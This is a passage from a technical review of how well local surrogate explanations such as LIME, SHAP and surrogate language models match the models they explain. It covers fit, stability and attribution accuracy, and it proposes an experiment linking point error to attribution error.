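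The trade-off between R² and stability follows from the noise formula for regression slopes. Suppose the model is smooth and LIME draws samples from a wide region, then weights them with a narrow kernel. With ten features, halving the kernel width leaves about a thousandth (1/2¹⁰) of the effective number of samples, which makes the slopes about 32 times as noisy. The model is also closer to a straight line in the smaller neighbourhood, so R² rises and the smaller misfit halves the noise, leaving the slopes about 16 times as noisy as before. If LIME drew the same number of samples directly from the smaller neighbourhood, the fit would improve and the noise would halve. The trade-off therefore comes from reweighting distant samples, and other sampling schemes need not have it.

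Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured both for a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular data sets. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between the attributions from repeated runs, which is 1 if the attributions always have the same proportions. They compared LIME's usual linear surrogate with a decision tree and with the neural decision tree they propose, whose smooth splits can adapt to the model. The table shows results for four of the data sets.

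| Data set | Linear: R² | Linear: stability | Neural tree: R² | Neural tree: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.980 | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.998 | 0.713 | 0.990 |

The linear surrogates for California Housing and Diabetes are equally stable, although one explains 30% of the variation in the model's output and the other 89%. Switching to the neural tree improved the fit on seven of the eight data sets but reduced stability on all eight. A surrogate flexible enough to fit the model more closely can also fit random variation in a particular sample.

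The high stability of the poor linear fits is what we should expect with enough samples. For d independent features and n equally weighted samples, the noise formula implies an average cosine similarity of roughly

1 / (1 + d(1 − R²)/(nR²)).

With eight features and 5,000 samples, this is 0.996 for an R² of 0.3 and 0.9998 for an R² of 0.89. A poorer fit makes the attributions noisier, but at this sample size the difference is too small to matter.

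Cosine similarity is also a lenient measure. Two attribution vectors with a similarity of 0.98 are still about 11 degrees apart, and small coefficients can swap ranks without changing the score much. In Chugh and colleagues' tests, which measured the overlap of the top five features and used only 500 queries, LIME scored between 0.65 and 0.77. Depending on which study they read, someone could conclude that LIME is almost perfectly reproducible or that its top features often change.

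*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports R² and feature overlap for 18 combinations of data set and neural network, with 100 inputs each and ten random seeds. Overlap is the Jaccard index of the top five features before and after adding a little noise to the input being explained. This is a stricter test than rerunning the explanation on the same input, because the model may really behave differently at the new input.

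The correlation between R² and overlap, calculated from their results for LIME, is 0.58. It falls to 0.32, which could easily be due to chance with 17 cases, when one network trained on Covertype, a data set about forests, is left out. For that network, LIME had an R² of 0.026 and an overlap of 0.311, both by far its lowest scores in the study. An R² near zero may well be a bad sign, but above that level R² did not distinguish stable explanations from unstable ones very well. On the credit data, for example, LIME's overlap was perfect for a model where its R² was 0.385, but only 0.899 for one where its R² was 0.831.

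When methods are compared, the one with the higher R² sometimes has the higher overlap and sometimes the lower. ABLE fits its surrogate to pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the nearest decision boundary. One of its variants had a higher average R² than LIME (0.906 against 0.502) and a slightly higher overlap (0.915 against 0.878). CALIME, which generates samples that respect estimated causal relations between the features, also had a higher average R² than LIME (0.612), but its overlap was much lower (0.435). For one network trained on breast cancer data, R² was 0.236 for LIME and 0.911 for CALIME, while overlap was 0.902 for LIME and 0.357 for CALIME. Part of this contrast may arise because Khadka and colleagues calculated each method's R² on that method's own kind of neighbourhood, which gives a higher score to a method whose samples lie where the model is simple.

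Fit and reproducibility therefore need separate checks. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists a neighbourhood R² for local surrogates alongside stability under small input changes and different random seeds. It recommends choosing the measure that suits the explanation's purpose.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Amparore and colleagues tested whether explanations are predictive by using the surrogate to work out how to change the model's decision. Their framework, LEAF, moves the explained point to the nearest input at which the surrogate outputs 1/2, the boundary between the two classes, and then checks how close the model's output there is to 1/2. The score, called *prescriptivity*, is 1 if the model's output is exactly 1/2 and 0 if it is as far from 1/2 as possible.

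In an example that they picked for its high score, a neural network gives a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart risk of 0.81. Changing the three features in the explanation, including systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, lowers the network's output to about 0.49. That corresponds to a prescriptivity of about 0.98. (The formula in the paper for the size of the changes is correct only if a single feature changes. With three features it would overshoot the boundary, so the software presumably uses a different one.)

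Most explanations of complex models were less useful for changing a model's decision than those of simpler models. On the caffeine data, this usefulness, called prescriptivity, was high for the linear and logistic models. It was poor for the nearest-neighbour classifier, the neural network and the support vector machine, whichever method Amparore and colleagues used and however many features they kept. Keeping more features increased SHAP's local concordance for all six models, meaning that its prediction came closer to the model's output at the explained point. But it did not make SHAP's explanations useful for changing the decisions of the three models with poor prescriptivity.

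This is the clearest separation of the two qualities in LEAF's results, and the definition of prescriptivity explains it. The score depends on the surrogate's error at the new input, not at the explained point, so a surrogate can match the model perfectly at the explained point and still be far off at the boundary. The two errors would be more closely related for inputs near the boundary.

Companies often keep the internals of their language models private, so researchers study an open model and hope that their findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested when this is reasonable, with a larger comparison of outputs and attributions. Their surrogates are independent language models rather than fitted regressions, so the results apply to LIME only by analogy. But they show that inferring agreement on attributions from agreement on outputs can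 be misleading.

The main experiment tested eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. For each prompt, Chlenski and colleagues recorded each model's log-odds for "True" over "False". They then deleted one sentence at a time and took the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution. For each of the 55 pairs of models, they calculated the squared correlation between the two models' outputs, and between their attributions. The table gives the median over the pairs.

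| Prompts | Agreement on outputs | Agreement on attributions | Pairs that agree more on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is True | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer is False | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| True, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| False, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

Over all prompts, the models agree much better on outputs than on attributions. Much of the agreement on outputs arises because both models can tell true statements from false ones. Their outputs form two clusters, one for each answer, and the distance between the clusters produces a high correlation even if the outputs within a cluster hardly match. Within a single answer, the gap between output agreement and attribution agreement shrinks or disappears. Among prompts that both models answer correctly, the models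 agree better on attributions than on outputs, although Chlenski and colleagues present this comparison only as a diagnostic because it selects a special subset of prompts.

This effect does not apply to attributions, because they are differences between two outputs of the same model. If one model's log-odds are always 3 higher than another's, their outputs differ on every prompt but their attributions are identical. Likewise, an error in a linear surrogate's intercept does not change its slopes.

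Random variation does not explain why agreement on attributions was only 0.451. When Chlenski and colleagues reran the models, they found that even the noisiest pair could have reached 0.913. The observed agreement was still well above the 0.175 that remained after shuffling attributions among similar segments of the prompts, so the structure of the prompts alone does not account for it. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered agreement on attributions to 0.168, while agreement on outputs stayed at 0.719. Two models may therefore appear to use the same evidence at one level of detail and not at another.

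Agreement on outputs was still useful for choosing a surrogate, because the pairs that agreed most on outputs also tended to agree most on attributions. Across the 55 pairs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.94.

Chlenski and colleagues also have some evidence about which individual explanations a user can trust. They used Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for six hosted models and ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence for 82% of the prompts, compared with 47% in the rest. Choosing a sentence at random would find GPT-4o's most influential sentence for 29% of the prompts in the top third, and choosing the one that shares the most words with the question would find it for 63%. Ranking the prompts by the surrogate's confidence in its answer did not help, either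 with Qwen or with a second surrogate, Llama 3.1-8B.

The study comes closest to testing the point error on prompts that a hosted model answered wrongly. In the same top third of prompts, when Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two models had the same most influential sentence 66–80% of the time, depending on the hosted model. When Qwen answered correctly, and so disagreed with the hosted model, this fell to 40–49%. Here, a mismatch between the outputs on a prompt did indicate a mismatch between the attributions. But the comparison covers only the hosted model's errors on a single data set, and it records whether the two answers differ, not how large the gap is. The study leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they do not provide the necessary probabilities.

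### Comparisons with a known answer

Accuracy is harder to test because we need to know the correct attributions. With only two features, we can sometimes read them off a plot. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest on points that form two interlocking half-moons and compared its decision boundary with the straight lines that LIME fitted for three inputs. The lines followed the overall arrangement of the two classes instead of the boundary near each input. For one input, the nearby boundary slopes downwards, but LIME's line slopes upwards.

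They then measured how well the surrogate separates the classes within a given radius of the explained point. LIME did significantly worse at small radii than at large ones. Measuring only over a wide neighbourhood would therefore have missed the wrong slopes that the scores close to the explained point revealed.

The suggested measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random input from the first class than to one from the second. Adding a constant to all the surrogate's predictions changes its point error but not its AUC. The low AUCs at small radii therefore show that the surrogate ranks nearby inputs incorrectly because of errors in its slopes, not its intercept.

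Laugel and colleagues proposed centring the samples on the nearest part of the decision boundary instead of on the explained point. The average scores within a small radius were as follows. (The text gives the radius as 20% of the largest distance in the data, but the caption of the table says 5%.)

| Data set | LIME | LIME with a narrower kernel | Samples centred on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
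| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

A narrower kernel helped on the half-moons but made little difference elsewhere. Moving the samples to the boundary helped everywhere, but the explained point is then no longer at the centre of the neighbourhood. The procedure does not ensure that the surrogate is accurate at that point, so a user who checked only the error there might reject the surrogate that describes the boundary best.

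Later work has fitted and tested surrogates at many kernel widths. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) compared LIME with two other methods, LEMON and their own HF-LIME, on five data sets. LEMON also fits a linear surrogate but draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood. HF-LIME samples in the same way as LEMON but fits a surrogate made of connected straight pieces. The table shows each surrogate's error (the root mean squared difference between surrogate and model) for a random forest trained on the wine data.

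| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| 4.0 | 0.545 | 0.120 | 0.065 |

Shrestha and colleagues matched the test region to the kernel width and found that LIME's errors were smallest in the narrowest neighbourhood. The 2018 study by Laugel and colleagues took a surrogate fitted over a wide region and tested it close to the explained point. The two studies measured different things, which is why their results may look opposite.

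Low errors at small widths don't necessarily mean that the surrogate's slopes are informative. A model's output usually varies little within a tiny neighbourhood, so even a constant surrogate, which has no attributions, would have a small error there. Dividing the error by the variance of the output, as R² does, would show how much of the variation the slopes explain, but the comparison uses the undivided error.

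LIME's error at the largest width is above 0.5. A constant guess of 1/2 could never do that badly, because a forest's output lies between 0 and 1. The error is probably this high because the test covered a much wider region than the fit. For features with a standard deviation of 1, a kernel width of 4 gives LIME's weighted samples a standard deviation of 0.97, by the formula from Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem. The test samples would have a standard deviation of about 4, so LIME's straight line would have to extrapolate far beyond the samples it was fitted to. The same coefficients can therefore have a low or high error depending on which neighbourhood the tester chooses. The distance measure matters too. In an image-analysis experiment, *ConceptSMILE* (2026) found that replacing the cosine distance with the Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions, improved the surrogate's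 fit in several cases.

In 2021, Goode and Hofmann developed visual diagnostics for LIME and demonstrated them on a forensic model that judges whether two bullets came from the same gun. They found that some explanations depended on LIME's settings and that the surrogate sometimes oversimplified the model. Their plots let an analyst see such problems, but don't test whether the surrogate's coefficients are less accurate when its prediction error is larger.

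Simple models allow a more exact test, because we can calculate each feature's true contribution. Rahnama and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to linear regression, logistic regression and naive Bayes models, and found that both methods can be inaccurate even for these. This agrees with the theory of tabular LIME, in which binning alone distorts a linear model's coefficients. Measuring the surrogate's point error in such a test would take almost no extra work.

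Good fit to the model also doesn't guarantee that an explanation describes the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a linear regression fitted directly to the data. This surrogate covered the whole data set, but a local surrogate is also fitted to the model's predictions rather than the actual outcomes. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed that people can deliberately construct high-fidelity explanations that mislead users.

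### The missing experiment

A limited literature search found no study that correlates point error with attribution error across individual inputs. Koriche and colleagues, for instance, recorded LIME's point error for each of their 160 explanations but did not compare the coefficients with a correct answer.

Such a study would not be difficult to run. Researchers could use models with about ten present/absent features, evaluate every combination (1,024 for ten features), and calculate the exact limit coefficients, Shapley values and effect of removing each feature. For the gradient, they could use neural networks with numerical features. At each of several hundred inputs, they would run the surrogate about 20 times with its default settings, using the average point error to estimate the misfit and the spread of the coefficients to measure reproducibility. They would then calculate the attribution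 error separately for each target.

The researchers should compare the point error and the attribution error within one model and one set of settings. If they pooled a linear model with a neural network, both errors would probably be larger for the network, and the point error would seem informative even if it did not show which inputs had unreliable attributions. The BoolQ results show how large this effect can be. Both errors also need a common scale across inputs, because the model's output may vary ten times as much around one input as around another. The researchers could divide the point error by the standard deviation of the output in the neighbourhood, and the attribution error by the length of the correct attribution vector. Finally, they should check whether the point error adds any information beyond R².

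We can calculate how strong a correlation to expect in a favourable case. Take models whose d present/absent features interact only in pairs, with interaction coefficients drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. A surrogate with unlimited samples and equal weights then has a point error of minus the sum of all interactions. Its error on removing feature j is twice the sum of the interactions that involve j. Over many such models, the correlation between the squared point error and the total squared error on single removals is

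2√(d − 1) / d.

For two features, the correlation is 1 because a single interaction determines both errors. It falls to 0.6 for ten features and 0.28 for 50, because interactions of opposite sign increasingly cancel in the point error but still affect the individual removals. About 20 inputs would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.6, and about 100 to detect one of 0.28. The correlation would be higher if some inputs had much stronger interactions than others, because both errors would be larger for those inputs.

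When samples are placed symmetrically around the explained point, the surrogate's error at that point depends on the even part of the model, while its slopes depend on the odd part. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the point error to correlate with how closely the slopes match a smooth model's gradient. The experiment would show whether real models nevertheless tend to have large even and odd parts at the same inputs.
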